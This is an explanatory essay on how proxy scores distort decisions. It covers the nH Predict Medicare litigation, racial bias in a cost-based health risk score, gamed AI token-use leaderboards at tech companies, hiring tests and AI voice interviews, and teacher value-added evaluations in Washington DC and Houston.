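The case is named after Gene Lokken, who went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group accepts that he was having physical therapy in early July and that it did not cover the services he received after its denial. It denies nearly all the allegations about its conduct.

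In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining question is whether it kept that promise, which is narrower than whether the target distorted care. If coordinators trying to meet a margin sent cases to physicians too early, but physicians made every denial themselves, UnitedHealth might have kept its promise and patients might still have lost care they needed.

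The most informative ruling for outsiders may be the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). In March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs:

- its policies on nursing-facility claims since 2017, before it used the tool;
- documents on what nH Predict was for and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
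- the savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth;
- records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors.

The staff records could show whether the 1% margin affected anyone's pay or job. Elkins did not require the company to hand over the tool's source code or data, so the case may reveal more about how managers used the forecasts than about how accurate the forecasts were. She postponed the question of whether nH Predict decided coverage.

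No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and gave around December 2027 as the expected date for the case to be ready for trial. These dates may slip because, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer on 1 September and asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

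### Why reversals on appeal do not give the error rate

The plaintiffs also claim that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm had "a 90% error rate", a figure repeated in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. They base this figure on the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge reversed. However, across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2022, patients appealed fewer than 10% of refused prior authorisations.

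Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them and 90 of those appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has re-examined the other 900 denials. The true error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all 900 were correct, to 99%, if all were wrong. According to The Hospitalist, only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, and an investigator could learn almost nothing from them about the other 998.

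People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case the 90% figure is too high for denials in general. But patients may also give up because they are ill or have no relative to make the phone calls, so the lack of an appeal doesn't show that a denial was right. A reversal doesn't always prove a mistake either, since the nursing home may have sent better records afterwards. Appeals also review the coverage decision rather than nH Predict's forecast, so calculating the tool's error rate would require comparing its forecasts with the time patients needed.

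A sample of all denials avoids the bias of counting only those that were appealed. The federal health department's inspector general examined such a sample from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's rules and should have been approved, according to the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That figure covers many insurers and kinds of care, so it isn't nH Predict's error rate. Reviewers could estimate that rate much more closely by applying the same method to a sample of stays that ended near the date the tool forecast.

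### Past spending as a measure of illness

Obermeyer's doubts about length of stay follow from his earlier research on a different score, which did harm even though staff were under no pressure to match it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan studied commercial software that selected patients for extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and more appointments. They estimated that health systems applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

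The researchers had records from a large teaching hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The software used insurance data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past bills, to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. It did not use race. Patients scoring in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctor, who considered whether they would benefit from it.

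The researchers tested the score by comparing it with how ill the patients were. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Medical tests also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score, so the gap did not come merely from how doctors recorded diagnoses.

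The software predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients. The researchers attributed the gap to unequal access to care and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

An accurate prediction of cost can be a biased measure of need. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $5,000 of care a year for white patients and $4,000 for Black patients, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000. A white patient then qualifies with four illnesses, but a Black patient needs five. Removing race from the data does not help, because the software is trained to predict bills that already reflect the difference.

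To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. When doctors considered the patients referred to them, they corrected only a small part of the imbalance.

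The researchers then used the same kinds of data to train three models, which predicted total cost, avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and the number of active chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total cost model and 26.7% under the illness model. Yet the models were about equally good at finding patients who would go on to have high costs or many illnesses. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one model to another, even though the choice nearly doubled Black patients' share of those who would get help.

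The software's manufacturer repeated the single-hospital analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to build a version that combined predictions of cost and health. In a test on existing records, this version cut the excess of chronic illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%. The test does not show how many hospitals later switched or whether their patients became healthier.

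News reports identified the software as Impact Pro, made by Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought naviHealth the following year. Optum replied that its customers should add social and economic information to such tools and never substitute them for a doctor's knowledge of a patient. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to investigate and to stop using the software unless it could show that the tool did not discriminate. In 2024, the federal health department issued a rule that bars health providers and insurers receiving federal funds from discriminating through software that supports decisions about care. The rule also requires them to look for tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, though looking only for race would not have identified Impact Pro, because it did not use race as an input.

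The two tools need different remedies. Impact Pro's score was misleading from the start, before anyone could have adapted to it, and the researchers could correct most of the bias by predicting something else. A better forecast would not fix nH Predict as long as managers expected staff to keep within 1% of it, because patients would still recover at different speeds. Dropping the margin would restore coordinators' discretion, but the forecast would still be based on past stays, some of which patients cut short because they could not pay.

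Predicting illness instead of cost also has a weakness if payments depend on the prediction, because software usually counts illnesses from the diagnoses that doctors and insurers record. Medicare already pays Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses, which gives the plans a reason to record as many as they can.

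## Office work: activity scores and counts of AI use

NaviHealth judged its case managers partly by how long patients stayed in nursing homes. Other employers measure what office staff do at the computer, by counting keystrokes, mouse movements or the minutes someone appears online. These counts are easy to collect, but they leave out reading, thinking and talking. An analyst who spends an hour reading a printed contract and half an hour persuading a colleague not to sign it would be recorded as inactive for 90 minutes. Activity can also be faked with a device that moves the mouse.

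*Monitoring, Streamlining and Reorganizing Work with Digital Technology* (Christl, 2023) examines software from the German company Celonis. One Celonis product can capture screen recordings, keystrokes, mouse clicks and clipboard contents from up to 2,500 employees. Employers can also use Celonis software to rank named workers by speed and productivity. Christl worked mainly from the company's documentation, which is good evidence of what the software can do, but not of how many employers use it this way or how workers respond. There is more evidence about how workers respond to a newer measure of office activity, the amount of text they exchange with AI models.

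### What a token count measures

Many software engineers now work with coding agents, AI programs that write and change code on instruction. Providers usually charge for these by the *token*, a unit of text that an AI model processes, about four characters long by OpenAI's estimate. An employer can therefore also see from the bill who uses the agents and how much. In 2026 the practice of increasing one's token count became known as *tokenmaxxing*.

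The token count depends heavily on session length, because the agent resends much of the earlier conversation to the model with each new request. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) at the software company JetBrains found in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that a typical request contained about 400 times as many tokens as the reply. Suppose the first request in a session has 10,000 tokens and each later one has 1,000 more than the last. Ten requests then total 145,000 tokens, and twenty total 390,000. An engineer who works in one long session can therefore easily outrank a colleague who does the same work in several short ones.

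### Meta's Claudeonomics

According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), Meta's head of personnel told staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year. An employee then built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It counted the tokens used by more than 85,000 staff and listed the top 250 with titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days it logged about 60 trillion tokens, or roughly 700 million per employee. The top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Munis calculates that this person's use could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at list prices, though large customers often get discounts.

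The leaderboard disappeared in April 2026, two days after the news site The Information reported on it. According to a notice on the page, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said that the employee had taken it down voluntarily, not at the company's request. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, instead credits Meta with the decision and suggests, only as a possibility, that the company had noticed the waste. Meta also had a separate, official dashboard of engineers' token use.

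The size of the leaderboard and its removal are well documented, but the accounts of gaming come from unnamed employees. Engineers told Gergely that many colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens to little effect, and that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. One engineer linked some service outages to carelessly generated code. None of them could say what share of the 60 trillion tokens was wasted. Another engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model. If so, heavy use would have been the goal rather than a proxy, but the engineer had no evidence beyond the incentive itself.

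Meta's leaders gave staff conflicting messages about token use. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said publicly that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. "Keep doing it," he said. "No limit." In an April memo, however, he warned that token use was not a measure of impact, according to 龙's Chinese-language report, *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. By then, token use was one of the hundreds of figures that Meta's performance management system tracked.

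In a September memo, two Meta executives told engineers that the company would not use token counts or dashboards of AI adoption to evaluate their impact. Managers were to consider the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. The executives also reported that engineers made 93% of code changes with help from AI agents. With adoption that high, managers can no longer distinguish engineers by whether they use AI at all.

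A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company had always evaluated people on their contributions. That could be true even though the system tracked token use, since managers may have ignored the figure. About two dozen employees dispute Meta's account in a lawsuit filed in July, according to Shopifreaks (2026). They say that layoffs in May penalised people on medical or parental leave, who could not increase their AI use while away. Meta denies the allegations. If the employees are right, the count had the same flaw as Deliveroo's reliability score, which treated a protected absence as poor performance.

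### Amazon's KiroRank

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and in early 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. A developer could meet the weekly goal with a single useful task but had an incentive to keep using tokens, because each one could improve their leaderboard position.

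Employees told the newspaper in May that some colleagues were inflating their totals by automating unneeded work with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that can sort email or release code. Amazon replied that the tool helped thousands of employees automate repetitive tasks.

Amazon told staff that statistics on their AI token use would not count in performance evaluations. Several employees didn't believe it because they thought managers were watching the figures anyway. Amazon had recently stopped showing the statistics to whole teams, but managers could still see them. A person familiar with the matter said that Amazon discouraged managers from judging performance by token use.

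Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* reports that one employee deliberately climbed the ranking after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. The employee automated prompts unrelated to the job and called it "the most fun I've had at work". If the account is accurate, AI use did come up in at least one review, although it may not have affected the employee's rating.

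On 29 May Amazon closed the leaderboard, known as KiroRank. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had been a beta version that only some employees used. Amazon announced internally that KiroRank had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, according to 404 Media. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated.

The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, gave staff a less flattering explanation, saying the leaderboard had begun with "good intentions" but created extra costs. He also reportedly asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Because this account comes from a named executive, it is stronger evidence that padding happened than the anonymous accounts alone, but it does not show how common the padding was.

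### Uber's budget

Uber ranked teams by their total use of AI tools and spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026). Praveen Neppalli Naga, the chief technology officer, said that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already" (Bratton, 2026, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said in May that Uber might be releasing more software, but that it was very hard to link rising AI use to more useful features for customers.

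A company can exceed its budget because a tool is useful and more people want it than expected, so the overrun does not show that anyone at Uber was gaming the leaderboard.

In June Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). By August Naga was describing costs as an engineering problem. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools while reducing its cost per token. It had changed the default model, reused stored text and let engineers see what they were spending. Naga said Uber had not achieved this by restricting access, which is hard to reconcile with the monthly cap.

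Naga did not say whether Uber's total use had gone up or down, and a lower cost per token does not necessarily mean a smaller bill. The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while companies' consumption grew by 450%. A company with those changes would have paid 2.75 times as much.

### When counting use makes sense

People often keep to familiar methods even when a better one is available. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, says that most people won't try something new without an incentive. He also worried about Amazon's approach, because employees will use more of a resource if they expect to succeed by doing so.

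A token count is quite informative when hardly anyone has tried the tools. An engineer with no tokens has not used the company's agents, so a manager can offer training or ask what is getting in the way. Early experiments may also be worth paying for even if most fail, since one engineer's discovery can help a whole team.

Shopify, an e-commerce company, used a leaderboard in this way in 2025. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the heaviest users about what they were building, so padding would have been embarrassing. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it can cut off an employee's access when spending suddenly jumps. Thawar told Gergely that this had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's systems. The evidence of success comes from the executive responsible. However, the design kept some human discretion,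 because a high number led to a conversation instead of a reward.

The argument weakens once most people use the tools and the employer still rewards higher numbers. An engineer at Microsoft admitted to Gergely that he asked AI tools questions the documentation already answered, and had them build prototypes he intended to throw away. He did this to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to top the ranking.

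Salesforce, a business software company, went further by showing engineers a minimum expected spend, at one point $170 a month across two tools. Engineers could also look up any colleague's spending. One engineer there said many aimed to spend slightly more than the average. If a whole team does this, the average keeps rising even if nobody's work changes.

### Do more tokens mean more useful work?

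Comparing heavy users with light users can be misleading, because they may have different jobs or skills. Agarwal and colleagues followed the same 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks in summer 2026 and compared each person's weeks with one another. They measured output in *commits*, sets of code changes that engineers save to a project. Their model was:

expected tokens = exp(c + d × log(commits) + w)

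Here c is the engineer's usual level of use, and w covers anything that affected everyone that week, such as the release of a new AI model. The coefficient d measures how much token use changes with commits. If d were 1, an engineer would use twice as many tokens in a week with twice as many commits. The estimate was 0.26, which means only about 20% more tokens. Conversely, weeks with twice as many tokens had about 10% more commits.

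Commits are a crude measure, and errors in them could make the relationship look weaker than it is. Correcting for this with the number of changed lines raised d to 0.48, still about half of what a proportional relationship would give. Delays between using an agent and saving the code did not explain the result either. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those at the 90th percentile of token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th.

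JetBrains had set no target for token use, so its engineers had little reason to inflate the count. The weak relationship therefore suggests that token use was a poor proxy for output even without gaming.

Up to about two fifths of the tokens did not vary with commits, and the researchers could not tell how much of that use was useful. Tokens that produce no commit are not necessarily wasted. An investigation that stops a bad project, for example, may use many tokens and produce no commit. In a separate survey at JetBrains, technical staff reported using coding agents for something other than coding, including analysis and planning, in 89% of their evaluations.

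Survey respondents reported saving a median of 10 hours a week, but people can misjudge how much time they save. In an earlier randomised trial of early-2025 tools, developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. At JetBrains, about half of those who described how they had lost time mentioned wrong or poor output. JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so its engineers may not be typical.

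*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the project). Merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer, a factor of about 20, while pull requests rose by a factor of about 1.7. Output increased substantially, but because pull requests were the target, developers had a reason to submit more and smaller ones.

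Agarwal and colleagues put several findings on a common scale by calculating how much more output went with ten times the token spending:

| Comparison | Extra output with ten times the spending |
| --- | --- |
| Different users, data from the analytics company Jellyfish | about 40% |
| Different developers, press summary of vendor data | about 100% |
| One company under the order to double pull requests | at most 76% |
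| Different engineers at JetBrains | about 30% |
| The same JetBrains engineer in different weeks | about 35% |

None of these figures shows what would happen if an employer ordered people to use more tokens. The first four could reflect other differences between people or periods, and the JetBrains engineers chose how much to use the agents.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two approaches in a simulation where AI models played employees supervising a coding agent, with instructions either to keep the agent working or to get a correct result cheaply. On a set of real software faults, the first group solved 48.8% and the second 48.2%, but the second used less than half as many tokens (9,400 per task instead of 21,100). On the hardest faults, however, the first group solved 39.8% and the second only 25.0%. This suggests that a company could lose useful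 work by discouraging long sessions on difficult problems. The simulated employees followed instructions and received no pay, so the study compares ways of working and does not test how people respond to a bonus.

### What companies measure now

By mid-2026 some companies had moved from encouraging AI use to limiting it. Microsoft introduced budget limits and told engineers that maximising AI use was not its goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. Budget limits control spending, but they mostly affect the heaviest users. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, and 36% of their use was unrelated to commits, compared with 51% and 52% for the other two thirds. Limits could therefore cut productive use along with waste.

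Some analytics companies divide token costs by merged pull requests and call the result a return on investment. Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of ratio can fall even when an engineer is using the agent no more skilfully. If the engineer makes twice as many commits in a busy week and uses 20% more tokens, tokens per commit fall by 40%. A new AI model can also change the ratio. In weeks when JetBrains engineers used a newly released model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits.

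Amazon's "normalized deployments" measure counts shipped code instead of tokens, according to the Miami Herald. This is closer to what customers receive, but a team might still raise the count by splitting one release into several, unless the normalisation corrects for size. Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers in October. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) reports that the guidance treats token use as a potentially useful signal but warns against making it a target. Engineers are to judge AI by its results for customers, the business and their teams.

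Those results may take months to appear, and many people contribute to them. Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording which task each agent session serves, so that a company can later compare the cost with the results. Such a record could show that an agent spent $300 on a prototype for a feature the team then dropped. Someone would still have to judge whether the prototype had saved the company from a bad investment.

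## Hiring and teaching: scores compared with managers' judgement

The supervisor who remembers that the conveyor broke down shows human judgement at its best, but other supervisors have favourites or trust their first impressions too much. Whether a score does harm therefore depends partly on the quality of the judgement it replaced. Hiring is one of the few areas where researchers have directly compared scores with human judgement.

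Psychologists have compared human judgement with statistical prediction since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish a clinical method, in which a person weighs the information informally, from a mechanical one, which uses a fixed procedure such as an equation. Both can use the same information, including an interviewer's ratings. Across studies of health and behaviour, Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to a later preface to Meehl's book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*,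 no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician. The gap looks larger in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found that experts lost accuracy when they combined the information in their heads, even if they knew the job and the organisation well. According to the abstract, reproduced by Decision Science News, formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) point out that employers and admissions officers nevertheless seldom use them.

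### A job test and the managers who overrode it

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. They could not name the job, but compared it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work. Staff turnover was a serious problem. Workers who left had stayed a median of 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training.

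An outside company sold the firms an online questionnaire about applicants' technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in work situations. The company had compared people's answers with their later performance to find the most predictive questions. Its algorithm rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged their hiring managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

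Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it, adjusting for location, date and local unemployment. Workers stayed about 25% longer where managers had the test results. The share who stayed at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points.

The researchers then looked at how often each manager went against the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant in the same pool went without a job, and divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible:

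exception rate = (Y × g + R × (g + y)) ÷ maximum

Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants not hired. Suppose four green, three yellow and three red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. Three green applicants are not hired, so the yellow hire counts as three exceptions. Hiring two reds would have counted as 14 exceptions, the maximum, so the exception rate is 3/14, or 21%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

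Managers who overrode the test more often made worse hires. Among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants, when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed about 6% less time. We would expect the opposite if managers overrode the test mainly because they had noticed something it missed.

The main difficulty with this evidence is that nobody can see how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The researchers partly got around this by looking at applicants who were passed over one month and hired in a later one. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. These applicants may have been the best of those the managers passed over, so the results can't be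 assumed to apply to applicants who were never hired.

The data also don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had declined would look like one who ignored the test. The pattern persisted in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where that is less likely to have happened.

Managers' discretion was not randomly assigned, so the study is stronger evidence of a link between frequent overriding and worse hires than of a need to ban overriding. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a ban could demoralise managers, and that some managers may know things the test can't measure. They also note that judgement may be more valuable in skilled jobs. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

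Staying in a job is itself a proxy, since a worker may stay because the job is a good fit or because no other employer has made an offer. The researchers also had output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so they were not giving up longer stays to get faster workers. But green, yellow and red workers also had about the same output, although managers had presumably hired only the most promising reds. The test helped to predict who would stay, but there is no sign that it predicted who would work faster. Predicting who will stay is valuable to an employer who has to train a replacement every few months, and would be much less so where most people stay for years.

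### AI interviews with human decisions

A test replaces part of a manager's judgement with a score. In the experiment described in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), software instead asked the interview questions, while people still decided whom to hire.

Their partner was PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, it randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, and it told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups,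 a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Led to a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Led to the applicant starting the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Led to at least a month in the job | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The company's recruiters had not expected these results. When asked for their predictions, 61% thought the AI's interviews would be of lower quality and only 15% thought they would lead to more offers.

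The last row amounts to a 17% increase in retention, which came from more people starting the job. This was partly because recruiters made more offers and partly because more of those who accepted passed the final checks and turned up. About 82% of those who started were still employed a month later, whether or not the AI had interviewed them.

The transcripts suggest why there were more offers. The AI covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Recruiters were also much more likely to end an interview early because an applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough. Some of the extra offers may have gone to applicants a recruiter would have cut off. The AI's recruits were just as likely to last a month, so there is no sign that this lowered the standard.

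Recruiters also weighed the information differently after AI interviews. At sites where applicants came in person, an interview rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points if the recruiter had done the interview, but by 4.4 points if the AI had. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test after AI interviews. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of better questions from that of recruiters relying less on their own impressions.

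The AI broke down in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to it. Successful remote applicants waited a median of 6.7 days for an offer after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after a human one, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not taken part in. In a survey that 14% of invited applicants completed, about 3% of those interviewed by AI felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with about 6% of those interviewed by a person. Only a few dozen people reported discrimination, so the difference is uncertain.

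Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the comparison of managers in *Discretion in Hiring*, but the outcomes are narrow. PSG judges its hires by whether they start and whether they last a month, which leaves out how well they treat customers. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the hires' productivity did not decline. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and PSG had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

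An interview can reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns. That is less of a worry in customer service, where speaking to people is most of the work. Jabarian himself thinks that present voice AI suits structured jobs with many applicants, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

Letting applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer could create a new proxy for ability. Of those who made a choice, 78% picked the AI, and they had somewhat lower test scores than those who picked a person. An employer could therefore treat picking the AI as a sign of low ability and mark down applicants who did so only to be interviewed late at night. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which weaker applicants end up worse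 off than under random assignment once employers treat the choice as a sign of ability.

### What a value-added score measures

In American schools, the judgement that scores replaced was often not very informative. According to Dee and Wyckoff's *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2013), principals traditionally made short, unstructured visits to classrooms and rated nearly all teachers satisfactory. Schools could not use such ratings to identify which teachers needed help.

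Average test results are no better as a guide, because some teachers start the year with pupils who are far ahead. A *value-added score* is an estimate of a teacher's effect on test results, adjusted for pupils' earlier scores. If pupils with a certain record average 60 on this year's test, and one teacher's pupils with that record average 63, the teacher's value-added score is 3 points.

These estimates are noisy because a class is a small sample. Suppose that luck, illness and events at home move each pupil's result by a standard deviation of 10 points. In a class of 25, they then move the average by a standard deviation of 10 ÷ √25 = 2 points. If teachers' true effects also have a standard deviation of 2 points, half of the variation in a single year's scores is noise. This is regressional error, as in the call-centre example. A teacher who scores 4 points below average one year can expect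 to score only 2 points below the next, with the same teaching. Averaging three years of scores would reduce the noise to a quarter of the variation, but would mean waiting three years. A disruptive pupil who affects the whole class adds noise that a larger class would not remove.

### IMPACT in Washington, DC

The public schools of Washington, DC, introduced an evaluation system called IMPACT in the 2009–10 school year. It combined several structured classroom observations with pupils' test performance to give each teacher a total score, and it attached unusually large consequences to that score:

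- Teachers in the lowest category, "ineffective", faced dismissal straight away.
- Teachers above that category but below 250 points were "minimally effective". They missed their usual pay rise, and the district would dismiss them if they did not reach 250 within a year.
- Teachers from 250 to 349 were "effective", with no special consequences.
- Teachers with 350 or more were "highly effective" and qualified for a bonus. Two such ratings in a row brought a permanent rise worth three to five years of seniority.

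Dee and Wyckoff compared teachers just above and just below each threshold. A teacher with 249 points is probably about as good as one with 251, but only the first faces dismissal, so any later difference between the two groups is likely due to the threat. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Among threatened teachers who stayed, performance improved by 0.27 standard deviations. At the upper threshold, the prospect of a permanent pay rise improved performance by 0.24 standard deviations.

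These gains are substantial, but the measure of performance was the IMPACT score itself, which teachers had a strong incentive to raise. Some of the improvement could reflect lessons designed to please an observer. The figure for threatened teachers also covers only those who stayed. If those least likely to improve left, the rest would look better on average even if no one taught differently.

The teachers on either side of a threshold were about equally good, so comparing them shows how people respond to a threat or a reward, but not whether IMPACT identified the right people to threaten. It also provides little evidence about teachers far from the thresholds. *Incentives, Expectancy, and Social Identity* (2022), which follows IMPACT over seven years, finds that much of the response depended on how difficult the task was and on teachers' race.

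The US Education Department's research reviewers, the What Works Clearinghouse (2014), decided that the study did not meet their standards. The paper lacked the information they needed to check whether the groups had lost teachers from the data at different rates and whether the groups were alike at the start. This is a reason for caution but does not show that the result is wrong. The review covered the 2013 working paper, before a journal published Dee and Wyckoff's final version (2015).

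Earlier experiments with bonuses based only on test scores mostly failed, which makes the results from Washington more interesting. In Nashville, mathematics teachers could earn up to $15,000 if their pupils reached ambitious targets, but researchers detected no effect on test results or teaching. Bonuses of up to $3,000 in New York did not raise school performance and may have lowered it. IMPACT also rewarded what observers saw in the classroom, which teachers control more directly than test results. But it offered coaching and threatened dismissal too, so the observations may not explain its results. A programme in Chicago that included observations did not raise pupils' achievement either, although it paid out less than planned and never included the value-added scores it was supposed to use.

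### Houston's unverifiable scores

Houston's school district also evaluated teachers on several measures, but between 2012 and 2014 pupils' test performance made up half of the total. Wherever possible, the district measured it with EVAAS, a value-added system from the software company SAS. EVAAS divides a teacher's estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is, and puts anyone below −2 in the lowest of five categories. If the errors are normally distributed, about 23 of every 1,000 truly average teachers will fall below −2 each year by chance.

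Teachers could lose their jobs because of low scores. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the school district's 2012 goal of keeping no more than 15% of its "ineffective" teachers, whom it identified by their value-added scores. The district judged principals partly on whether it met this goal. It never came close, but 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The district said it did not dismiss anyone solely because of low scores. Yet four teachers received letters saying that its board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them because their pupils had made too little progress.

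Seven teachers and their union had sued in 2014, and others joined later. Their strongest argument was that nobody outside SAS could check a score. The company treated its software as a trade secret and did not share it even with the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. When teachers asked why the district couldn't recalculate a score that contained a mistake, the district replied that it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's result.

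Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test and whose urine samples could not be retested because they no longer existed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. Smith held that the teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial.

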